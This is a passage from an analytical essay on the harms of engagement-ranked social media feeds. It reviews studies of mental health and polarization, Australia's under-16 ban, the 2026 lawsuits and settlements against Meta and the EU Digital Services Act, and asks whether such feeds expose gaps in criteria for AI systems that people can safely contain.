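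The effects that a small trial misses could even have the opposite sign. A chronological feed rewards people who post constantly, so adopting one for everybody might encourage more spam and propaganda than the trial would show. Some users might also leave for a rival with a worse ranker, as the extra time on TikTok and YouTube in the 2020 trial suggests.

Cunningham thinks the hidden effect could be large but doubts that social media accounts for most of the rise in American polarization. The rise began about 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan anger. Cunningham adds that other countries have not seen a similar increase, although Stray and colleagues cite research that found long-term increases in some.

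## Well-being and the difference between leaving alone and leaving together

Few studies of well-being isolate the effect of the ranker. The feed experiments by Stray and colleagues and by Piccardi and colleagues found no lasting effects on well-being or emotions. The best-known studies of mental health compare having access to a platform with not having it. They find small average effects, which are hard to interpret because one person leaving a platform is very different from everybody leaving it.

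### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, expanded to other colleges in stages, and opened to the general public in September 2006. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates Facebook opened at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008.

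Their method compares changes over time at colleges with and without Facebook. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that depression rises from 20% to 25% of students at a college that gets Facebook, and from 20% to 23% at a college that is still waiting. Depression at the first college would probably have risen three percentage points without Facebook, as it did at the second, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the remaining two points.

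On average, Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise in depression from 25% to 27% of students, or 200 more depressed students at a college of 10,000. The effect is about 22% as large as that of losing a job.

The effects were larger for students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness. In the group at highest risk, more students began therapy or took antidepressants. The effects also grew with time, and five semesters of access raised a student's chance of a depression diagnosis by about 32%.

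Facebook opened first at more selective colleges, where students already had worse mental health. The method allows for a constant difference between colleges, but the estimate would be wrong if mental health at the early colleges had been getting worse faster for some other reason. To check this, Braghieri and colleagues compared students at the same college in the same semester who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time. The results again suggested that Facebook was harmful. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, criticizes most research in this field but counts this study among the few whose design may support causal conclusions.

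Engagement ranking can hardly explain the effect, because Facebook had no news feed when it spread through the colleges. Braghieri and colleagues think students were comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus, and so probably missed more parties, and for those with credit card debt. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more, although reported drinking changed much less. A modern ranker might make such comparisons worse by selecting the posts that hold a user's attention, or weaken them by showing strangers' posts instead of classmates'.

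### Paying people to leave alone

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and two other economists paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 1,600 people took part in the trial, and those who left reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who stayed.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial so far, which was part of the same collaboration with Meta as the chronological-feed experiment. The trial included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and paid the others $25 to deactivate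 for only the first week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, which would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The average change across both platforms and all three questions was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook had about a fifth of that effect.

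The Instagram result is less secure. The researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and some would probably look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the Facebook effect still met their standard for significance, but the Instagram effect did not. Reason (2025) raised this objection when a post on X highlighted the Instagram result.

The effects also varied between groups. Leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 standard deviations, while leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 more than younger users. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the differences need confirmation. They also found no significant difference in effect between people who started in better and worse moods, which fits poorly with the finding that Facebook's arrival harmed vulnerable students most.

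This trial does not isolate the ranker's effect either. It also does not compare using social media with not using it, because people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. People who left Facebook reduced their total app use by only nine minutes a day. If most ranked feeds affect mood in the same way, a trial in which people switch from one to another would show little of their combined harm.

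### Whether a small average matters

Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025) asks whether these effects are large. Allcott and colleagues report that a similar measure of distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Leaving Instagram had an effect about 17% as large in that age group.

Sceptics reason that if social media were the main cause of such a decline, leaving it should help much more than it does in trials. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) gives three reasons why that may not follow. The trials measure the effect of quitting, often after years of use, and quitting may not undo the effect of joining. They last weeks, while teenagers use social media for years. Like the feed experiments, they also don't measure the effects of other people's use.

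The college study avoids the first and third problems because it measures the effect of Facebook's arrival on whole campuses. Its estimate is about 40% larger than the 2025 trial's. This is some evidence that trials of individuals miss part of the harm, but not that they miss nearly all of it. The comparison is rough because Facebook, its users and the survey questions all differed between the two studies. The effect in the college study also grew over five semesters, which is a better reason to think that short trials understate the harm.

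An improvement of even 0.06 standard deviations could matter if it applied to everyone. By the earlier tail calculation, it would reduce the number of people with severely low mood by about 13%. But the trial did not measure severe illness, and it provides no evidence that the effect was uniform. Braghieri and colleagues also caution that worse mental health does not prove that Facebook did more harm than good overall, because it has other benefits, such as easier contact with distant relatives.

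### The collective trap

People's choices suggest that they benefit from social media. They could delete the apps for free, but most would want a substantial payment to do so. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn, who also co-wrote the study of VK in Russia, tested whether this inference holds when everyone's friends use the same platform.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students in 2023 to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Students first priced leaving alone, then leaving if the researchers had also offered every other participating student at their university money to leave. Finally, they chose between keeping everyone's accounts and deactivating all of them, including their own. To encourage honest answers, the researchers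 told students that these choices might be carried out.

A positive amount in the table is a payment students would require, and a negative amount is one they would make.

| Question | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users: leave alone | +$55 | +$47 |
| Users: leave after others have had the same offer | +$39 | +$37 |
| Users: everyone leaves | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
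| Non-users: everyone else leaves | −$65 | −$39 |

The average TikTok user would have to be paid $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 for everyone, themselves included, to quit. These amounts are consistent. If a world where no student has TikTok is worth zero to the user, the present situation is worth −$24, because the user would pay $24 to escape it. Quitting alone would be $55 worse, or −$79. The user therefore keeps the app, even though they would prefer that nobody had it.

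Non-users, who are already in the position that users want to avoid, provide a check on this arithmetic. On average, they valued that position at −$65 for TikTok, fairly close to the −$79 implied by the users' answers, although the two groups contain different people.

A student's continued use of TikTok shows only that using it is better than being the one student without it, although economists often treat a purchase, or continued use of a free product, as evidence that the product makes the customer better off. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked people who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it, the most common reason was fear of missing out. Engagement is similarly misleading because a ranker's log records a visit the same way whether the user came for pleasure or to avoid being left out.

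In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users on average stay away from an app that makes them worse off. They can do so because staying away has no downside for them. If other people's use makes staying away painful, a platform can harm people who fully understand it and have complete self-control.

The Instagram evidence is weaker than the TikTok evidence. Fewer than half of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave, and the median user would have to be paid $10 to accept it. Both samples may also overstate the trap, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

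Another difficulty is that nobody experienced a mass departure, so the students' prices are predictions about an unfamiliar situation. The researchers had promised a mass departure only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, which they never did. Students in the Instagram experiment thought on average that there was a 45% chance of this happening. In a separate hypothetical question, just 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without TikTok, so some may have wanted only a month's break for their campus.

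General dislike of phones or technology companies probably doesn't explain the results. When the researchers asked another group about map apps, users on average wanted a large payment to give them up, even if everyone else lost them too.

The trap concerns whole platforms. Bursztyn and colleagues did not offer students an Instagram with a chronological feed, which some might have preferred to both the existing app and a campus without Instagram. A ranker could strengthen the trap by leading friends to talk more about the feed, but the trap would exist on any platform that people use mainly because others do.

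People in the deactivation trials felt slightly better after leaving alone, but leaving alone can still have large disadvantages. The trials measured mood, and a student can feel calmer without Instagram and still mind not hearing about a party. The 2025 trial also included only people who were willing to leave for $25 a week, and fewer than 1% of those invited completed it.

### The dispute over adolescents

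The college study and the deactivation trials covered college students and adults, but the public argument is mostly about younger teenagers. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt argue that social media is a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. They point out that depression among American teenagers began to rise steeply in the early 2010s, as smartphones spread, that it rose most among girls, and that heavy social media users are more often depressed.

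In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt also describes something like the collective trap. Parents give a child a smartphone because the child's classmates have one, and a family that refuses leaves its child isolated. Haidt therefore wants communities to act together and recommends no social media before 16.

The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reached a different conclusion in 2019 from surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge and Haidt replied that this figure combined boys with girls and social media with television, which hid a stronger association between social media and depression in girls. A weak correlation also can't show that a cause is minor if nearly everyone is exposed to it, as in Rose's example of a population where everybody smokes.

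Candice Odgers, another psychologist, reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024 and objected that researchers looking for large effects had mostly found small, mixed or no associations. Depression may also lead teenagers to use social media more, which would explain part of the correlation. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* adds that economic conditions have plausibly harmed teenagers' mental health too, and that it is very hard to tell how much of the decline each cause explains.

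A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the research for *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024). It concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media had changed adolescents' health across the whole population. The committee accepted that platforms could harm some young people and help others, such as those who find online the friends they lack at school.

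This conclusion is compatible with large effects on a minority. Orben, Przybylski and two colleagues found in British data that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at certain ages, including 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys.

Most of this dispute is about correlations, and there is reason to distrust those cited by either side. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own participants, the results differed unpredictably from those of the experiment and sometimes had the wrong sign. Correlations are therefore poor evidence of either harm or safety, whether they are strong, as among girls, or weak, as among all teenagers.

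The experiments better support the narrower claim that social media makes some young women's mental health worse. They do not establish that it caused most of the national decline. The surveys cannot show what the ranker contributes, because they usually measure how many hours teenagers spend online, not how a platform chose what they saw. That gap also matters in the lawsuits over addictive design, which concern particular platform features.

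### Australia's ban

A law that removed a whole age group from social media could show what happens when people leave together. On December 10, 2025, Australia became the first country to require platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts (*From Phreaking to Sneaking*, 2026). The platforms include TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, YouTube and X.

So far, few children have left. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the first results from eSafety, the Australian regulator:

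| Share of under-16s | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Use a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Use a platform without an account (the difference) | 33.5% | 39.4% |

About a fifth of account holders lost or gave up their accounts, but only about one user in twenty stopped using the platforms. According to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026), account ownership fell significantly on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. eSafety blamed weak age checks and is investigating five of the platforms.

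A University of Newcastle team found much the same when it followed 408 adolescents from before the ban until three months after it began. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, and that between 15% and 19% of adolescents used a fake account to reach them. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but not among 12- and 13-year-olds.

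A later survey found little sign that enforcement had improved. In July 2026, 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 said they had kept or created at least one account since the ban, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024.

iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports that the Australian government defended the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages. Such laws can be worthwhile even if many teenagers break them. But the collective trap suggests that partial compliance could be worse for some children than either full compliance or no ban. If most of a class stays on Snapchat, the few who obey are like the student who leaves alone.

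The early figures are therefore almost no evidence of whether leaving together improves mental health. If leaving improves a child's mood by 0.1 standard deviations and 4.4% of children leave, the average for all under-16s improves by only 0.0044 standard deviations. Even a comparison of two surveys of 4,000 children each would have a margin of error about ten times as large. Researchers would learn more by comparing schools where most pupils left with similar schools where few did, provided that pupils' mental health had not already differed between the two groups.

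eSafety's study will run for two years, as The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) notes, so it may yet provide a better test if enforcement improves. Researchers will also have to track what replaces the banned platforms. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports that nearly 22% of children were using Pinterest, and that their use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly. Restrictions on access may not be the only useful measure, either. Research described by Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, suggests that parents, schools and the age at which children start may matter just as much.

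The ban might incidentally provide evidence about the effects of personalized ranking. The ranker usually has less personal history for a child who watches YouTube without an account, and the share of children using platforms this way has grown by about six percentage points. If their well-being changed while their viewing time stayed the same, personalized ranking would be a plausible cause. But children who lose an account also lose the ability to post and to message friends, so researchers would have to separate those effects from the ranker's.

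## How law assigns responsibility when there was no accident

American courts and European regulators have begun to hold platforms responsible for effects whose size researchers still dispute. Many of the American cases use ordinary liability, which Aguirre's safe harbors would leave in place for narrow systems. Under this rule, a company can be at fault even if nothing malfunctioned, because it can be careless in choosing a design that works as intended. Diffuse harm is hard to fit into the rule for other reasons.

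### Proving harm one person at a time

Suppose that social media causes 26% of the depression among a state's teenagers, and that nothing distinguishes those cases from the rest. The chance that it caused any particular depressed teenager's condition is then 26%. A plaintiff normally has to show that causation is more likely than not, so all of these teenagers would lose, and the companies would pay nothing for the cases they caused. If the share were 51%, all of them could win, including the 49% whose depression had other causes.

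Plaintiffs can often supplement evidence of average effects with their own medical records or logs of late-night use. These records are most convincing for people who became seriously ill after very heavy use. A user who sleeps ten minutes less each night has no claim worth a lawyer's time, even if 100 million others lose the same ten minutes. Most teenagers use several platforms, so each company can blame the others. It can also blame bullying, poverty or family trouble.

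Section 230, which barred the Rohingya refugees' claims, is a further obstacle in the United States. Plaintiffs therefore tend to blame a platform's design instead of particular posts.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes a campaigner who saw the verdict as an end to the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children". In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by July 10 Meta had appealed (AP, 2026).

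California law makes causation somewhat easier to prove than the 26% example suggests. Careless design must be a "substantial factor" in the injury, meaning more than a trivial one, but not necessarily the only cause. The verdict concerned the addictive design of whole services, so it does not establish what the ranker contributed. Endless scrolling and notifications might have held this woman's attention even with a much simpler ranker.

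Thousands of similar suits are pending. Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that Section 230 made them immune, but on August 10 the Ninth Circuit denied their appeal (CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*). The ruling lets the suits continue but does not make the companies liable. In a case due for trial in November, two plaintiffs alleged that features such as endless scrolling had kept them hooked and harmed their mental health (CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Meta settled with them before the trial (CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*).

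Free-speech critics object that a design cannot hook anyone without content. Nobody would scroll for hours through videos of drying paint, they argue, so a suit about scrolling is a suit about lawful posts. This is a good argument against treating design and content as fully separate, but it does not show that design has no effect. The same posts could hold people longer in an endless feed than in one that stops after 20 items.

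A negligence suit can succeed without a malfunction, but it requires a seriously injured person who can prove causation. It therefore suits harm concentrated in a minority better than a slight loss for everybody. The total cost could still influence design, since 3,000 awards of $6 million would total $18 billion.

### Public nuisance in New Mexico

A state can avoid proving individual injuries by claiming a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the general public shares. New Mexico made this claim against Meta in a suit it filed in December 2023. On August 6, 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million to reduce the harm (First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*).

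In March, a jury had already found, on a separate claim, that Meta misled the public. To count the violations, jurors estimated how many people under 18 would not have used a platform if Meta had properly informed them of its risks. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. This method adds up many small wrongs without requiring proof that any of these young people became ill.

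For the nuisance claim, Biedscheid adopted an analogy Meta had proposed, in which the platforms are a factory, the posts and advertisements are its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation are its pollution. Meta argued that its services are private, but the judge found that their effects spread into schools, hospitals and police work. One psychiatrist described children in crisis sleeping in emergency-room hallways until a bed became free.

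The spread of the harm matters because many private losses do not automatically make a public nuisance. Under a rule Judge Biedscheid quoted, polluting a stream is not a public nuisance merely because it deprives 50 or 100 landowners of water, but it becomes one if it kills the fish in a navigable stream, because everybody then loses the right to fish. His second basis was that Meta's platforms endangered the health of the whole community, which he compared to a 1940 case about a man who practised medicine without the necessary skill.

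#### The evidence of causation

Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils along with published research, and estimated that 26% of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. The figure was 20% for anxiety and 15% for sleeping less than eight hours. Ward also estimated that social media had caused at least one mental health problem in 1 in 10 children aged 11 to 17.

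Epidemiologists call such a share an attributable fraction. In the simplest case, if a share *p* of the population is exposed and exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, the fraction is

*p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1))

To use invented numbers, if 70% of teenagers were heavy users and heavy use made depression 1.5 times as likely, the fraction would be 0.35/1.35, or 26%. The formula gives the harm that social media causes only if *R* measures a causal effect. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey, but the survey could not record all of them, and depression may lead teenagers to use social media.

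Ward's estimate is high compared with the best evidence from natural experiments. Facebook's arrival at American colleges raised the share of students with depression from about 25% to 27%, which would make Facebook responsible for about 7% of cases (2/27). The comparison is loose because Ward studied younger people, a later period and all social media.

Three of Meta's experts testified that the research did not definitively show that social media harms mental health. Judge Biedscheid rejected their analysis as too restrictive and preferred witnesses who had considered the evidence as a whole. A civil court has to decide which side's evidence is stronger, so its finding can be reasonable even if the scientific question remains open. The judge added that, even setting aside Ward's percentages, engagement-driven design would very probably increase anxiety, depression and sleep loss.

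#### Other companies and other causes

Meta pointed out that New Mexico's teenagers have many other problems and use other apps more. In a national survey, 73% of teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram. Biedscheid replied that a contributor to a nuisance is liable even if others also contribute, citing a California case against makers of lead paint. He also applied the rule that a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if its victims were already vulnerable.

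These contributions did affect the amount. The state's plan covered 15 years, but Biedscheid allowed five and reduced the fund further to reflect Meta's market share. Treatment accounts for $420 million of the $567 million fund. With the jury's penalties added, Meta owes $942 million, less than six days of its 2025 profit of about $60 billion (AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). Meta disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal (The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund*, 2026).

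The appeal may test how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer, partly because it feared that almost any product could become a nuisance. The same worry applies to feeds, since a rule that covered their cumulative harm could also cover cars, sugar and television.

### The relief concerning the feed

Meta's ranking algorithm was central to the evidence against the company. Arvind Narayanan testified that recommendation algorithms "play a very central role" in Meta's apps and that the company could optimize the algorithms for well-being or for what users value in the long run. A 2023 internal presentation stated that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms."

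Some of the harm came from recommending people instead of posts. In a 2019 internal test, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. The recommender was working as designed when it connected users with accounts that matched their interests.

The state asked for changes to Meta's algorithms, but the First Judicial District Court did not order any change to how feeds rank posts. Biedscheid called the requests "vague and aspirational" and compared them to putting the factory in receivership. He thought that changing how Meta displays posts would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also declined to restrict autoplay and infinite scroll, for similar reasons and because restricting only Meta could send users to its rivals. He wrote that industry-wide rules were a matter for legislators or the executive. New Mexico's attorney general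 also wants lawmakers and Congress to act, according to KUNM's *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action* (2026).

Biedscheid barred Meta from recommending minors' accounts to adults who are not connected to them. He also required the company to keep its data library open to researchers, with university boards instead of Meta deciding who qualifies. Better access could eventually help researchers measure the ranker's effects.

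The two halves of the order are hard to reconcile. The judge treated engagement-driven design as Meta's own conduct when deciding liability, so Section 230 did not protect it, but when deciding the remedy he treated ranking as so closely tied to other people's posts that Section 230 probably does protect it. One case he relied on held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own "expressive activity". That reasoning removes Section 230 protection but strengthens the claim that ranking is speech.

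Meta makes a similar claim about speech in its *Complaint* (2025) against California's attorney general, which describes its feeds as curated through algorithms that its employees design. In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation by its own standards as protected expression, but left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected too. An engagement ranker falls between these two cases, because it learns from users' behaviour but people choose the weights.

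A nuisance claim suits diffuse harm better than a negligence suit does, because a state can win with population statistics. It still comes late, since New Mexico law allows a judge to act before harm occurs only if the harm is highly probable. Slight effects that never show up in hospitals or classrooms, such as a little more hostility between voters, might also be hard to present as a public nuisance.

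### The states' settlement

Meta settled a larger case for $17 billion before a verdict. A group of states had sued the company in federal court in 2023, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. The states told jurors that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people and put profit ahead of safety, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class (Law360's *'Profits Won'*). *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta had estimated the possible penalties at up to $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered very unlikely.

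On August 26, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). A federal judge approved the main deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Only New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and Florida's attorney general called the payments "peanuts" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

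California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the new limits for users under 18. They go further than New Mexico's in several respects:

| Feature | New Mexico order | States' settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together | Two hours a day by default; a parent can lift the limit |
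| Night | No push notifications from 10pm to 7am, with exceptions | The same hours for notifications, plus a default block on use from midnight to 6am |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Banned |
| Feed ranking | No change | Option of a non-personalized feed |
| Oversight | Meta's reports to the court twice a year | Independent auditor |

Meta agreed to offer an alternative to its ranker a few weeks after a judge declined to order changes to the ranker. The effect may be small if few teenagers choose the non-personalized feed. In the experiment on X, only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. One teenager quoted by Stocktonia urged Meta to make the non-personalized feed the default. Meta said the changes would set a new standard and urged TikTok and YouTube to follow (Daily Journal). If they agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour, which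 would be a step towards teenagers leaving together instead of alone.

The states alleged deception, unfair design and the collection of young children's data. Deception is easier to prove than illness, because a state can compare a company's public statements with its internal research. But a company that described its risks honestly would defeat the deception claim without changing its ranker. The settlement leaves the causal question undecided, since the jury never reached a verdict.

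### A duty to assess risk in advance

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These risks include harm to elections, public health and minors, as well as serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being. Companies have to consider how their recommender systems affect each risk. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, which can include changing the recommender.

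The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has to show that a company's assessment or measures were inadequate, but not that a feed made anyone ill. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

The Commission used these powers early in 2024 against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users with points for watching and liking videos. TikTok had launched the rewards in France and Spain without first assessing whether they could be addictive. It suspended them within days of the Commission opening a case, and later promised not to bring them back in the EU. The Commission did not have to wait for evidence of harm, so the case did not establish how harmful the rewards were.

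In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app broke the law through its addictive design. The finding covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. The Commission thought TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and suggested changes that included adapting the recommender. TikTok called this description of its platform false. A preliminary finding gives a company the chance to respond before the Commission makes a decision. The Commission has also been investigating since 2024 whether Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms encourage addictive behaviour in children.

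The Act separately gives users the right to a feed that does not rely on profiling. A Dutch appeals court upheld an order requiring Meta to let users in the Netherlands see posts chronologically, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (Roya News' *Change in Content Display on Instagram and Facebook in the Netherlands* (2026)).

Free-speech critics, including Republicans in the US Congress, argue that a duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" lets officials pressure platforms to suppress lawful opinions. The objection has some merit, because a company facing a large fine may remove or demote more than the law requires. It is weaker against the TikTok case, which concerns how the app keeps people watching, regardless of what the videos are about.

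The European route depends less on an incident than the other two, but it relies on companies to look for harm in their own products. Independent auditors check the companies' assessments, and the Commission can reject them. However, the Act sets no limit on how much depression or hostility a ranker may add, so a company can describe a risk at length without estimating its size.

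## Does the feed refute the criteria, and can they be repaired?

A critic could use engagement feeds as a counterexample to tests of coupling and worst-case damage. The argument has four premises:

1. Feed rankers pass these tests.
2. Feed rankers cause serious aggregate harm.
3. The harm comes from optimizing for engagement, and not only from users or business models.
4. A test for AI that people can safely contain should catch such harm.

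If all four premises are true, the tests are incomplete. They could still be a good way to find systems that fail suddenly and badly.

### How tightly coupled is a feed?

Whether a feed passes depends partly on what counts as the system. The low coupling scores given earlier are for only a ranker and a screen. But users, publishers and politicians react to the ranking and to one another, so perhaps they belong to the system too. Williams and Yampolskiy took this view when they gave the chatbot Tay a high coupling score. Supporters of bounded AI also consider the model together with the software and human oversight around it.

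This wider system is tightly coupled for some effects and loosely coupled for others. A false rumour can spread through a town before officials have time to respond, as seems to have happened in Mandalay. When politicians learn to write angrier posts because the ranker promotes such posts, the change takes months or years, and the company could adjust the weights at any point. A high score therefore seems right for rumours and a low one for mood or polarization.

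A high score for rumours might be a reason to limit how quickly people can forward messages, but it would not help a regulator find slow harm, because it gives no reason to start measuring depression. Widening the boundary also makes the test less informative. Newspapers and supermarkets have customers and suppliers who react to them, so if everything that reacts to a system is part of it, most large businesses are tightly coupled.

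So feeds pass the criteria on slow harm, at least under the usual scoring. A strict regulator could still place a ranker in Aguirre's tier 2 and demand a limit on the risk of "major harm".

### If the measured harm is small

Trials that change people's feeds have found small effects on polarization and no lasting effect on well-being. In the experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in life satisfaction whether participants switched the algorithm on or off.

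A trial of that size could miss an effect that matters. With two groups of 2,500 people, the margin of error is about 0.055 standard deviations, although researchers can reduce it by adjusting for people's earlier answers. The trial would often miss a true effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which by the earlier tail calculation would add about 12% to the number of people with severely low mood. It could just as easily miss an improvement of the same size.

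The critic can avoid this dispute by claiming only that the tests could not have stopped a harmful product, rather than that they have let one through. The tests would give a feed the same score whether it harmed nobody or caused 100,000 extra cases of depression a year. That is a defect even if no feed has caused such harm, just as a smoke alarm without a battery is defective even if the house never burns down. This argument requires only that a feed might do serious harm while working as intended.

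### Users, business models and optimization

Angry posts spread partly because people like to read and share them, and platforms pursue engagement because they sell advertising. A sceptic can argue that the ranker merely reflects what users and advertisers want. In *A new framework for understanding algorithmic feeds and how to fix them*, the computer scientist Laura Edelson compares feeds to vehicles built for different purposes. She argues that companies' business models drive their design decisions, and that the safest design is sometimes not the most profitable.

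Advertising affects what users see through the objective the company gives the ranker, so it is not really a rival explanation. A charity that ranked the same posts by the same formula would produce the same feed. Users' tastes don't fully explain the feed either. The Bluesky experiment assigned people to feeds at random, and the engagement ranker still showed them more outrage than the chronological one did. William Brady told Northwestern University that, at least over two months, the ranking affected what people saw more reliably than it affected what they did.

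Elon Musk's politics are a more serious rival explanation for the results on X. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranker already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. The slant is therefore probably not due only to his preferences, although this does not prove that optimizing for engagement caused it.

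A larger problem is that the best evidence of serious harm and the best evidence about ranking come from different studies. VK appears to have increased hate crime in some Russian cities, and Facebook's arrival seems to have worsened students' mental health, but those studies measured the effects of whole platforms. The trials that isolate a ranker found changes in what people saw, a small effect on polarization and a shift in some political views, none of which is clearly a serious harm. No study has yet both found serious harm and traced it to the ranker, so the critic's second and third premises are each plausible, but their combination remains unproven.

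### Television, sugar and cars

Television keeps people on the sofa, sugar adds a little to most people's weight, and exhaust fumes slightly shorten lives across whole cities. These harms occur even when nothing malfunctions. If diffuse harm counts against feeds, it seems to count against these products as well, and a test that flags everything can't distinguish safe products from unsafe ones.

Unlike a chocolate bar, a feed varies from person to person and changes in response to how each person uses it. It differs less from television, because broadcasters use ratings to decide what to show, although they choose one schedule for millions of viewers while a ranker chooses separately for each person and learns from the result. This probably makes feeds better at holding attention, but it does not show that they are more harmful, and sugar may well do more damage.

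Cars are the most useful comparison. Regulators crash cars into barriers to see whether the people inside would survive, and they limit exhaust fumes separately. Exhaust fumes do not refute the crash test, because it was not meant to measure them. But regulators would be wrong to exempt a car from the exhaust limits because it did well in the crash test.

The fourth premise therefore depends on what a company gains by passing. If a good score shows only that a system is unlikely to escape human control, slow harm from feeds is no objection to the criteria. If a system that passes is also excused from scrutiny for other kinds of harm, the feed is a fair counterexample.

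### What Aguirre proposes for feeds

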